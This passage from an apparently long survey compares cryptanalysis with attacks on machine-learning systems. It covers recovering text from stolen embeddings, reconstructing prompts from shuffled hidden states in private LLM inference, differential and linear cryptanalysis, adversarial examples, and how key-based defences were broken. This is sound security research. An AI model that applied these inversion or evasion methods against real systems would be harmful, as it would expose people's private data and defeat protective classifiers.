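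The designers' analysis of brute-force attacks has a similar gap. They calculated, from the number of possible pixel values, that a wrong key would almost never produce an image close to the right one. But an attacker searches through keys, not pixel values, and the wrong keys in their test came from a range of $2^{32}$. If real keys come from the same range, an attacker can in principle try them all, as with InstaHide's random number generator. Each trial would take longer than with InstaHide, because the attacker has to adjust the noise for every key.

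### Turning embeddings back into text

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that represents the meaning of a passage. Companies store embeddings in databases to search documents by meaning. Nobody designed embeddings as encryption, but someone who steals such a database has the outputs of a function without its inputs.

Embedding a text does little to protect it if an attacker steals the vectors and can run the embedding model. The attacker can embed any number of texts and train a decoder on the resulting text-vector pairs. Because the attacker chooses the texts, this is closer to a chosen-plaintext attack than a known-plaintext one. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leading method of this kind needs a separately trained decoder for each embedding model.

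The vec2vec method works without input-output pairs. The attacker has a collection of stolen embeddings from an unknown model and cannot query that model, but knows, for example, that the texts are in English. The attacker can also run a different embedding model, and tries to translate the stolen vectors into that model's embedding space, for which decoding tools exist.

This is possible because different models tend to place texts in similar arrangements. If one model's vectors were a rotated copy of another's, the distances between texts would be the same in both, and an attacker could find the rotation by lining up the two clouds of points. Real models differ in more complicated ways, so vec2vec trains a network to translate between them. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, which pushes the translations towards a realistic overall distribution.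 Training also penalises the translator if a vector translated there and back doesn't return to where it started, or if similar texts don't stay similar. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) had trained networks against each other in a similar way to match words in different languages.

This resembles a ciphertext-only attack such as counting the letters of a substitution cipher. (This comparison is also added here.) Like letter counting, vec2vec needs plenty of material. The table shows how often a translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates, for one pair of models:

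| Embeddings from the unknown model | Correct target closest |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

With a million embeddings, the figure was between 82 and 100 percent for all 20 combinations of text models tested. But it ranged from 1 to 100 percent on medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training texts. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

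They then applied an existing decoder to the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For some pairs of models, the output revealed information about as many as 80 percent of the emails, according to ratings by another language model. The decoder produced fragments and paraphrases, far from the exact plaintext a codebreaker would recover. For an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval", it produced "The upcoming expense statement" followed by a garbled date. Such output could still expose names, dates or financial details.

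### Shuffled hidden states

Someone who sends a prompt to a language model may want to hide it from whoever runs the computation, but the intermediate values can reveal it. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes an attack on models split across several machines. The attacker reconstructed much of a prompt's wording from the vectors passed between the machines.

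Some private inference systems shuffle the numbers in a hidden state vector into a secret order. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) might become (0.7, 0.3, −1.2). An activation function such as GELU acts on each number separately, so another party can apply it to the shuffled list, and whoever knows the secret order can then restore the original one. This takes much less computation than working on encrypted numbers.

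*PermLLM* (2024) defends shuffling by arguing that there are too many possible orders to guess. The attention scores alone have more than $32!$, or about $10^{35}$. But shuffling doesn't change the values, so an attacker who knows the model can calculate the hidden state for a candidate prompt, sort its values and the shuffled ones, and check whether they match, without finding the order. *PermLLM* acknowledges this but assumes that the attacker would have to try every possible input.

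The search can be much shorter in models that process text from left to right, where each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who sees a separately shuffled vector for each position can recover the prompt one token at a time, starting with the first. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token prompt would take at most 320,000 trials, compared with about $10^{45}$ if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once. Rounding or added noise could make the matches less clear, and also shuffling the positions would make the search harder. In *PermLLM*, the shuffled values go to the user, who already knows the prompt, so the model's owner cannot use them to recover it.

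*CENTAUR* (2024) tested attacks on the intermediate values of private inference. The best attack recovered over 90 percent of the private data from unshuffled values, and the attacks did much worse on shuffled ones. However, the attacker made no attempt to work around the shuffling, so the test gives little evidence of how well shuffling protects against an attacker who sorts the values first. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues studied attacks on private third-party inference in *Hidden No More* (2025), which *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) cites.

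### What a useful encoding has to reveal

In all these cases, the attacker exploited structure that the encoding preserved for a model to use. The attack on NeuraCrypt would fail against a truly random function, but nobody could train a classifier on that function's outputs either.

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* proves part of this observation. One theorem covers any encoding from which a network can learn a range of unrelated tasks. Suppose that models trained on the encodings can predict 100 unrelated yes-or-no properties of an image, each with 80 percent accuracy. An attacker who wants to know which of two images produced an encoding runs all 100 models on it. The predictions should match the encoded image on about 80 properties and the other image on about 50, so the attacker can easily tell which image was encoded.

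Another theorem applies to almost any useful encoding of a whole dataset, but gives a much weaker guarantee of the attacker's success. The attacker can find two datasets that differ in one example and guess which of them the owner encoded. For datasets of $n$ examples, the guess is right with probability roughly $1/2 + 1/(3n)$, which is about 50.3% for 100 examples.

An encoding designed for a single task could in principle hide everything except the label, for instance by replacing each image with its label. But whoever builds such an encoder must already know how to classify the images. A third theorem shows that either an attacker can distinguish the encodings of two images with the same label, or the scheme can be used to build a nearly perfect classifier. *NeuraCrypt is not private* extends this argument to encodings with secret keys and concludes that approximating NeuraCrypt's ideal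 is at least as hard as solving the classification problem.

These theorems are about distinguishing inputs, and none proves that an attacker can reconstruct an image from every useful encoding. The evidence for reconstruction comes from attacks on particular schemes.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by keeping the results secret too. A server can calculate with encrypted numbers, but only the holder of the key can read the answers. The attacker in the theorems trains a model on the encodings and looks at its predictions. A server could train the same way on homomorphically encrypted images, but it would learn nothing from the predictions because it couldn't read them. The protection ends when the owner decrypts and publishes the model, since a model can reveal information about its training data.

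This security requires extra computation, which Yala and colleagues in 2021 considered impractical for modern deep networks. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers also had to replace operations that homomorphic encryption handles badly, such as max pooling, and that the resulting classifiers were often less accurate.

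## Adversarial examples compared with differential cryptanalysis

An attack with adversarial examples depends on how a small change to an input passes through the network's layers, even though the attacker may have no secret to discover. Cryptanalysts study such changes with differential cryptanalysis, a well-developed method that Biham and Shamir (1993) set out in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

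### Following a difference through a cipher

The table below replaces each four-bit number with another. It comes from PRESENT, a cipher for small devices.

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 15 | 2 |

The difference between two numbers is their XOR. The inputs 0 and 1 differ by 1, and their outputs, 12 (1100) and 5 (0101), differ by 1001, or 9. Of the eight pairs of inputs that differ by 1, two have outputs that differ by 3, two by 7, two by 9 and two by 13. An input difference of 1 therefore leads to an output difference of 9 with probability 1/4, and never to one of 8. A difference of zero always stays zero, but no other input difference in this table leads to any particular output difference with a probability above 1/4.

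Suppose a toy cipher XORs its input with a secret number $k$, looks up the result in the table, and XORs the table's output with a second secret number $k'$. XORing two inputs with the same $k$ doesn't change their difference, because $k$ cancels out, and $k'$ cancels out of the output difference in the same way. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the table's two inputs and the difference between its two outputs without knowing either secret.

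The attacker asks for the encryptions of 0, 1 and 2 and receives 2, 11 and 1. The first two ciphertexts differ by 9. Among table inputs that differ by 1, only the pairs (0, 1) and (4, 5) produce that difference. The plaintext 0 enters the table as $k$, so $k$ must be 0, 1, 4 or 5. The first and third ciphertexts differ by 3. Among table inputs that differ by 2, only the pair (4, 6) produces that difference, so $k$ must also be 4 or 6, and is therefore 4. The table turns 4 into 9, and the ciphertext was 2, so $k'$ is 9 XOR 2, or 11.

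Trying all 256 keys would have been just as easy here. The method becomes useful in ciphers with many rounds, where the attacker can't see the difference that enters the last table and has to predict it. To do this, the attacker works out a likely path for the difference through the earlier rounds, called a characteristic. If the path passes through ten tables, and the step at each has probability 1/4, a pair of plaintexts follows the whole path with probability

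$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = 2^{-20},$$

assuming that the steps are independent. The attacker then needs about a million chosen pairs for each one that follows the path. In a cipher with 64-bit blocks, a pair of random outputs would show the predicted difference only once in $2^{64}$ trials, so even this rare path stands out.

To find the key, the attacker guesses some bits of the last round key, undoes the last round for every ciphertext pair, and counts how often the predicted difference appears. Heys tried this in *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* on a four-round cipher with 16-bit blocks, using a characteristic with a probability of 27/1024, or about 2.6 percent. With 5,000 pairs, the right value for eight key bits produced the predicted difference 2.44 percent of the time. The closest wrong value that Heys lists produced it 1.36 percent of the time, and many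 wrong values never produced it.

Biham and Shamir's main target was DES, a cipher with 16 rounds and a 56-bit key that was the American encryption standard before AES. They could break an eight-round version in under two minutes on a personal computer, using about $2^{14}$ ciphertexts. Their attack on all 16 rounds needed $2^{47}$ chosen plaintexts, about 140 trillion. This was impractical, but it was the first published attack on the full cipher that was faster than trying every key.

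### The avalanche effect

Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, revealed that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. Biham and Shamir found that one rearrangement of the same eight S-boxes would weaken DES, reducing the number of chosen plaintexts needed to attack 16 rounds from $2^{47}$ to about $2^{38}$.

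One design rule was that changing a single input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits. The table above has the same property. The cipher then sends these bits to different S-boxes in the next round, where each changes at least two more output bits. Each additional S-box that receives a difference makes the characteristic less likely, by a factor of at least four with this table.

This spreading produces the avalanche effect. *Memorization for Good* (2023) gives the usual criterion that changing one bit of the key or message should change about half the bits of the ciphertext. The effect is so typical of encryption that *Detecting Avalanche Effect in Adversarial Settings* (2026) proposes looking for it in running programs to catch ransomware as it encrypts files.

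AES spreads differences especially well. Any nonzero input difference reaches at least 25 S-boxes over four rounds, and each S-box turns a given input difference into a given output difference with probability at most $4/256 = 2^{-6}$. No four-round characteristic can therefore have a probability above $2^{-150}$. There are only $2^{128}$ possible blocks, so an attacker would run out of plaintexts long before expecting to see a pair that followed a given characteristic.

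### Linear cryptanalysis

Mitsuru Matsui introduced the other main attack on block ciphers, linear cryptanalysis, in 1993. It uses equations that hold slightly more or less often than chance. In the table above, the last input bit differs from the XOR of the second and fourth output bits for 12 of the 16 inputs, while chance would give 8. The bias of this relation is the distance between 12/16 and 1/2, or 1/4. An attacker chains such relations together so that the bits in the middle of the cipher cancel, leaving an equation between plaintext bits, bits near the end of the cipher, and key bits. If the $n$ relations are independent, their combined bias is

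$$\varepsilon = 2^{n-1}\,\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \cdots \varepsilon_n.$$

Ten relations, each with a bias of 1/4, give a combined bias of $2^{-11}$. Detecting a bias of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ known plaintexts, or about four million here. Daemen writes in *Propagation and Correlation* that differential cryptanalysis was the first chosen-plaintext attack to beat an exhaustive key search on DES, and that linear cryptanalysis was the first known-plaintext attack to do so.

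### Small changes that add up

The simplest adversarial examples are for a classifier with a linear score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, that chooses one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ (now a size limit rather than a bias). A change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$s(x + \delta) - s(x) = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

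The attacker reaches this maximum by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative weight.

With 784 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.1, each input contributes 0.001, and the score rises by 0.784. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. The score would typically move by only

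$$0.001 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.028.$$

The aligned change is 28 times as effective as random noise, although both change every pixel by the same amount. When the weights all have the same size, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. For a color photograph with 150,528 input values, it is about 388. A developer who tests a classifier with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a chosen change.

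A neural network's score isn't linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation near any input. The attacker calculates how the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$ changes with each input and moves every input in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. *VerIDeep* (2018) credits it to Goodfellow and colleagues, who wanted to make adversarial examples faster than earlier methods could.

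### Repeated steps and queries

The approximation can fail over a longer step, because the slopes change wherever a neuron switches. Suppose the attacker wants to increase

$$g(a, b) = a + b - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.04)$$

starting from (0, 0), and may move each input by at most 0.1. Both slopes are 1 at the start, so the fast method moves to (0.1, 0.1). But the neuron switches on at $a = 0.04$, and the output is only 0.02.

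An iterated attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. With steps of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.05, 0.05), where the output is 0.07 and the slope along $a$ is now −2. The second step therefore lowers $a$ and raises $b$, reaching (0, 0.1), where the output is 0.1. This is five times the result of the single step but below the best possible value, 0.14 at (0.04, 0.1).

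Iterated attacks can be much stronger than single-step ones, so resisting the single-step method is little evidence that a defence is secure. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence had withstood both the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack, but other researchers later defeated it with stronger attacks.

An attacker who can only query the network has to estimate the gradient. If the network returns scores, the attacker can measure the slope along each input, as in the extraction attacks. With 784 inputs, this takes 785 queries per gradient, or about 31,000 for an iterated attack with 40 steps. Making small random changes and keeping those that lower the score of the correct class takes fewer queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, calculate adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target.

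### One change for many inputs

For a linear classifier, the best change is the same for every input. In the example with 784 weights, adding it to an image raises the score by 0.784, which flips the label if the score was between −0.784 and 0.

Similarly, a universal perturbation is one small pattern that changes a neural network's answer on most images. An attacker can build one by going through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the attacker adds a small change that works on that image, then trims the total to the allowed size. *VerIDeep* credits universal perturbations to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and notes that they can work across network architectures.

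Among adversarial attacks, this has the most in common with a differential attack, a comparison that is added here as an explanation. Both attackers fix a difference and ask how often it has the desired effect on a random input $x$:

$$\Pr_x\big[E_k(x \oplus \Delta) \oplus E_k(x) = \Delta'\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\big[f_\theta(x + \delta) \ne f_\theta(x)\big].$$

The cryptanalyst wants a particular output difference $\Delta'$, whereas the network's attacker can accept any change of label. Both hope to find an input difference that works without knowing the secret key or weights. A good characteristic has roughly the same probability for most keys, and a universal perturbation may work on a network whose weights the attacker has never seen. But the cryptanalyst can derive the characteristic from the cipher's published design, while the attacker has to find the perturbation using some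 trained network and test whether it also works on the target.

### How differences pass through layers

The rest of the comparison in these paragraphs is also added here. When two inputs pass through a linear layer of a network, the bias cancels out of their difference, much as a round key does:

$$\big(A(x + \delta) + b\big) - \big(Ax + b\big) = A\delta.$$

The weights in $A$ do not cancel, and they are part of the network's secret, so an attacker needs the weights, queries to the network or a similar network to find a useful direction. A cryptanalyst, by contrast, can plan a differential attack without knowing the key.

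Differential cryptanalysis relies on probabilities because the values that enter each S-box depend on the unknown key. An attacker who has a neural network's weights has an advantage, because they can calculate exactly how a change to a particular image affects the network. At each ReLU, the difference passes unchanged if the neuron stays active, disappears if it stays inactive, and passes in part if the neuron switches.

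A small change to the input should scramble the whole output of a good cipher but leave a good classifier's label the same. A cryptanalyst therefore looks for regularities in a function that should appear random, while an evader looks for exceptions in a function that should be regular. If the change is random, the label will most likely stay the same. Such a predictable response would be a disastrous weakness in a cipher, but it is of no use to an evader. Designers in both fields sometimes prove limits on what small changes can do. The AES bound above is one example, and researchers have proved for some classifiers that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

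Gradients are another major difference. A bit is either 0 or 1, so an S-box has no slope, and a cryptanalyst can't change a key guess slightly and see whether the result improves. Someone attacking a network can follow the gradient and track progress before the label changes by watching the score of the correct class fall.

Differential and linear cryptanalysis may not suit even a cipher that contains a neural network. *Memorization for Good* proposes a cipher based on a language model and argues that neither method fits it, because the cipher doesn't work on sequences of bits and its ciphertexts have no discrete bit differences. The paper instead analyses the cipher with a security game that makes no assumptions about its internal structure.

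### A key or a single bad input

A cryptanalyst who finds a key can read every message encrypted with it. An attacker who finds an adversarial example usually gains only one misclassified input and has to search again for the next, unless the same change works across inputs. In this respect, adversarial examples are closer to two other kinds of cryptographic attack.

Hash functions turn a message of any length into a short value and usually have no key. Given one message, it should be impractical to find another with the same value, called a second preimage. Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to look for differences between messages that lead to identical hash values. They broke a two-pass version of Snefru, a hash function designed at Xerox, within three minutes on a personal computer, and could find several messages with the same value as a given one. A variant of the attack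 worked even if the attacker didn't know the S-boxes.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a cat "dog". Any picture of a dog already has that label, so the adversarial example is a second preimage of the label. Many pictures share each label, so finding another one counts as an attack only because it still looks like the original cat, whereas a second preimage for a hash function doesn't have to resemble any particular message.

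The other kind is forging the tag of a message authentication code. Carlini and colleagues compared networks to these codes when discussing extraction, and the comparison also applies to evasion. A forger gets a system to accept a message that the key's owner never approved, just as a spammer gets a filter to accept a message it should block. The comparison fits black-box evasion best, since a forger doesn't have the key and may learn only from the tags or verdicts the system returns.

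The two attacks differ in how one can check for success. Anyone with the key can check whether an authentication tag is valid, but no program can reliably check a classifier's label for every possible picture, because such a program would itself be a perfect classifier. Researchers usually get around this by allowing only small changes to a picture and assuming that these don't change its true label.

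Some defences do include a secret for the evader to discover. For instance, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a transformation with a secret key in front of the classifier.

### Changing only a few inputs

Nearly three decades after introducing differential cryptanalysis, Shamir turned to adversarial examples. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) asked how many values in an input an attacker has to change if each change can be any size. They concluded that for a network with $m$ classes, changing about $m$ values should be enough to make the network assign any input to any class, however deep the network is.

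The basic idea is to solve $m$ equations in $m$ unknowns. Suppose a linear classifier has three inputs and gives two classes the scores

$$s_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad s_2 = x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3.$$

The input (1, 0, 0) has the scores (2, 1) and belongs to the first class. The input (0, 1, −1) has the scores (0, 4) and belongs to the second. To give the first input the scores of the second while changing only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the attacker solves

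$$2x_1 + x_2 = 0, \qquad x_1 + 3x_2 = 4,$$

and gets (−0.8, 1.6, 0). This new input has exactly the scores of the second but still has the third value of the first. In the terms used above, it is a second preimage of the whole list of scores, not merely of the label.

A ReLU network is linear only until a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker has to work in stages. First, the attacker draws a straight line between the two inputs and records how the scores change along it. Then the attacker alters only the $m$ chosen input values to reproduce those changes in the scores, solving new equations whenever a neuron switches. The number of altered values stays the same however many stages this takes, because every stage alters the same ones.

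The attacker can get stuck at a crease if the equations on each side give a step back towards the other. Changing one more input, for a total of $m + 1$, lets the attacker continue. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out another kind of failure, in which the steps become ever smaller and never reach the target.

They tested the method on a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons that recognised MNIST digits with 95.72 percent accuracy. MNIST has ten classes, so they expected to need 11 of the 784 pixels, and chose the 11 whose values vary most across the training images. By changing these pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a picture of a 7 as each of the other nine digits. Many runs failed, but the method includes random choices, and repeated attempts eventually succeeded. They found no adversarial examples with ten pixels.

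Shamir and colleagues also studied a simpler classifier, in which flat boundaries divide the space of possible inputs into regions. Twenty boundaries can create more than a million regions. They argued that, when an input has more than about 250 coordinates, changing two of them is typically enough to move any point from one region to any other. In their simulation with 250 coordinates, two changes could reach only about 35 percent of the regions, but the share rose quickly towards 100 percent as they added coordinates.

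These results assume that the attacker has white-box access and calculates with perfect precision, that the network is piecewise linear, and that inputs may take any value. Real pixels can't be darker than black or brighter than white, so the method may call for an image that nobody can produce. Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that keeping pixels within range might mean changing more of them, but did not resolve the trade-off. They intended the method to explain why adversarial examples exist, and said it was slower and more complicated than existing gradient attacks and had no practical advantage over them.

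However, this argument explains only adversarial examples whose size is measured by how many inputs change, regardless of how much. The gradient sign attack changes every input a little. Repeated small changes to the same inputs don't increase the number of inputs changed, but they can add up to a large distance, so the argument doesn't carry over to other measures of size.

Shamir and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training a network on adversarial examples (adversarial training) would not remove the problem, because the network would still be piecewise linear and have the same number of classes. They thought filtering the image or adding random noise might work better, though noise could reduce the network's accuracy.

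Carlini and colleagues later cited the work as an earlier case of treating a neural network as just another mathematical function, which researchers can analyse without specific knowledge of machine learning.

### Few direct applications

Research that applies differential cryptanalysis directly to evasion seems rare, if any exists. Shamir and colleagues cite no work on cryptanalysis, even though Shamir helped invent the differential method. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) uses "differential" in another sense. Its method, DAEGEN, searches for an input on which two models for the same task disagree. Carlini and colleagues borrowed from differential cryptanalysis to recover weights rather than evade a model.

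The gradient sign attack loosely resembles linear cryptanalysis, because both replace a complicated function with a linear one (the comparison is this report's own). The gradient approximates the function well near one input, whereas Matsui's equations apply to all inputs but are false for many of them.

Researchers have also used neural networks to attack ciphers. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) builds on a method that Gohr proposed in 2019. The cryptanalyst encrypts pairs of plaintexts with a fixed difference and trains a network to tell the resulting ciphertexts from random data. If the network is right noticeably more than half the time on new examples, it has found a pattern that the cryptanalyst can use in a differential attack. The cryptanalyst doesn't have to specify a single output difference in advance, since the network can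 learn from many at once. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) instead trains networks to imitate a cipher without its key, and judges the cipher's strength by how many ciphertext bits they predict correctly.

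## Kerckhoffs's principle and defences with a secret key

Some researchers have tried to protect classifiers from adversarial examples by adding a secret key, so that everything else about the classifier can be public, as with a cipher. Researchers have also taken a rule from cryptography for testing defences that have no key.

### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote the one that became Kerckhoffs's principle: a system must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put it more briefly as "The enemy knows the system being used." Many people have to know how a cipher machine works, and if the enemy captures one, an army can change the key much more easily than it can replace all its machines.

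*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to defences against adversarial examples. It argues that defenders cannot reasonably expect to keep an algorithm secret, even from attackers with only black-box access. It allows them to keep a small amount of information secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't learn anything about it from queries. Defenders may use random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

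Researchers should therefore test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks are a poor substitute because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. A defender has to show that no attack works, so Carlini and colleagues advised people who invent a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

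### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design prevented an attacker from getting a useful gradient. Adversarial examples still exist for such defences, but the usual attacks can't find them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

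Rounding is a simple way to hide a gradient. Suppose a classifier rounds its single input $x$ to the nearest tenth, $r(x)$, and then chooses a class by the sign of

$$5 - 10\,r(x).$$

At $x = 0.42$ the score is 1. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. But $r(x)$ is always close to $x$, so an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the slope. This gives a slope of −10, so the attacker raises $x$. At 0.56 the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is −1, which changes the class.

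The table gives one defence for each of the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. The accuracy figures are for images under attack and come from different datasets, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Why the gradient is useless | Example | How the attackers got round it | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
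| Some steps have no useful slope | Turning each pixel into a string of ones and zeros | They used a smooth approximation to calculate the slope | 80% | 30% |
| The defence makes random choices | Resizing and padding each image at random | They averaged the gradient over many random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| The calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | PixelDefend, which uses another network to clean up each image | They approximated the gradient of the cleaning step | 46% | 9% |

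The designers of the random resizing had dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The defence in the top row combined its encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50 percent accuracy under the same conditions, so the encoding made the classifier less secure, probably because the designers had trained it against a weak attack. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

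Hiding the gradient resembles hiding a cipher's algorithm (this report's own comparison). In both cases the weakness is still there, and the defence works only until an attacker studies the design. The designers had published their methods, but their tests had not made full use of what an attacker would know. TraintoDefend failed for a similar reason. It disrupted only one step of the standard extraction attack, and an attacker could replace that step.

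In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a later failure of this kind, in a defence from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. When he ran the designers' own attack on some of the images, the accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack should make a classifier less accurate, so he changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the accuracy fell to 5 percent.

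Carlini thought defences for language models would be even harder to evaluate. Nobody has a formula that determines whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, and gradient attacks don't work directly on text. In 2025, researchers tried adaptive attacks on published defences for language models, and most of the defences failed.

### Why weights make a poor key

A classifier's weights, the obvious candidate for its key, don't meet the conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. Replacing them means retraining the network, and they leak through ordinary use, as the extraction attacks on small networks show.

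An evader may not need the weights. Adversarial examples made for one model often transfer to another trained on similar data, even if its architecture is different. This is why attacks through a substitute model, known as a surrogate, can work. The equivalent for a message authentication code would be if a tag computed with a random key were often accepted under the owner's key. Cipher keys are independent of one another, but two networks that learn the same task can make similar mistakes even when their weights are very different.

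Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured transfer with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some undefended and others with some defence against adversarial examples. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate did 4.6 points better than the undefended ones. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues calculated that this could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

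### Shuffling the pixels

If the weights can't serve as a key, a designer can add a separate one. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy rearranged the pixels of every image in the same secret order and trained a classifier on the results. They assume that the attacker knows the design, has the training and test data, and can see the label the classifier gives any input, but can't see the secret order or the rearranged images.

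The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A strong iterated attack made ordinary classifiers misclassify almost every image. With the secret order, the error was between 9 and 15 percent on MNIST and between 12 and 13 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The fast gradient sign method was more effective against the defence, with errors of 18 percent on MNIST and 27.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST. In the networks used for the stronger attack, the defence raised the error on unattacked images from 1 to 3 percent on MNIST and from 7.5 to 11.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

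There are $784!$ ways to order the pixels, or about $2^{6400}$, which is too many to try. But as with the substitution cipher, a large number of possible keys is little evidence of security. In a fully connected network, the secret order would give no protection against transfer. Each pixel has its own weights in the first layer, so training on rearranged images would produce the same kind of function with the weights in a different order. Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels. Rearranging the pixels destroys these patterns, so the network has to learn a different kind of function.

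This also makes the task harder. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested the method on CIFAR-10 and found an accuracy of 65.16 percent, compared with 95.45 percent for an ordinary classifier. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 62.63 percent, under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterated attack. Outsiders ran this test, but they did not use an attack designed for the defence, and none of the works discussed here reports such an attack.

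An attacker who can see labels for chosen inputs can also search for adversarial examples without knowing the key. Taran and colleagues left attacks that don't use gradients to future work. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which describes a network with a key built into its layers, acknowledges that someone with access to a protected system can still find adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs. These examples should not transfer to a system with a different key, so giving each system its own key can stop one successful attack from working everywhere. The paper concedes that this would be impractical for cheap mass-market devices.

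### Transforming small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya tried to preserve accuracy by dividing each image into small blocks and transforming every block with the same secret key. They tested three transformations: shuffling the values in a block, inverting half of them, or encrypting half of them with an existing cipher. They assume the attacker has the classifier's weights and knows the algorithm, but has neither the key nor any outputs computed with it.

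Encrypting blocks of 4 by 4 pixels gave the best overall results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.30 percent on ordinary images and 91.48 percent under PGD, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the figures were 72.18 and 71.43 percent. AprilPyone and Kiya also designed adaptive attacks, such as guessing the key, combining gradients from 30 keys, and training a surrogate with the attacker's own key. They reported that the defence withstood these attacks.

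Some versions have very few keys. A 2-by-2 block of a colour image contains 12 values, and there are only

$$\binom{12}{6} = 924$$

ways to choose the six to invert. An attacker with the weights and some labelled images could try them all and keep the one that makes the classifier most accurate. PGD had succeeded on fewer than 10 percent of images against this version, so the standard test gave no hint of the problem. Shuffling a 4-by-4 block, which has 48 values, allows $48!$ orders, or about $2^{203}$.

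Even that many keys did not protect the shuffling version. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke it without looking for the key. Their attacker replaces the secret transformation with a new function $h_\psi$ and trains it on labelled images, while keeping the classifier's weights $\theta$ fixed:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\big].$$

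The attacker adjusts $\psi$ to minimize the average loss. Once the classifier labels inputs correctly with the substitute in place, the attacker can calculate gradients through the substitute and the classifier, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real system.

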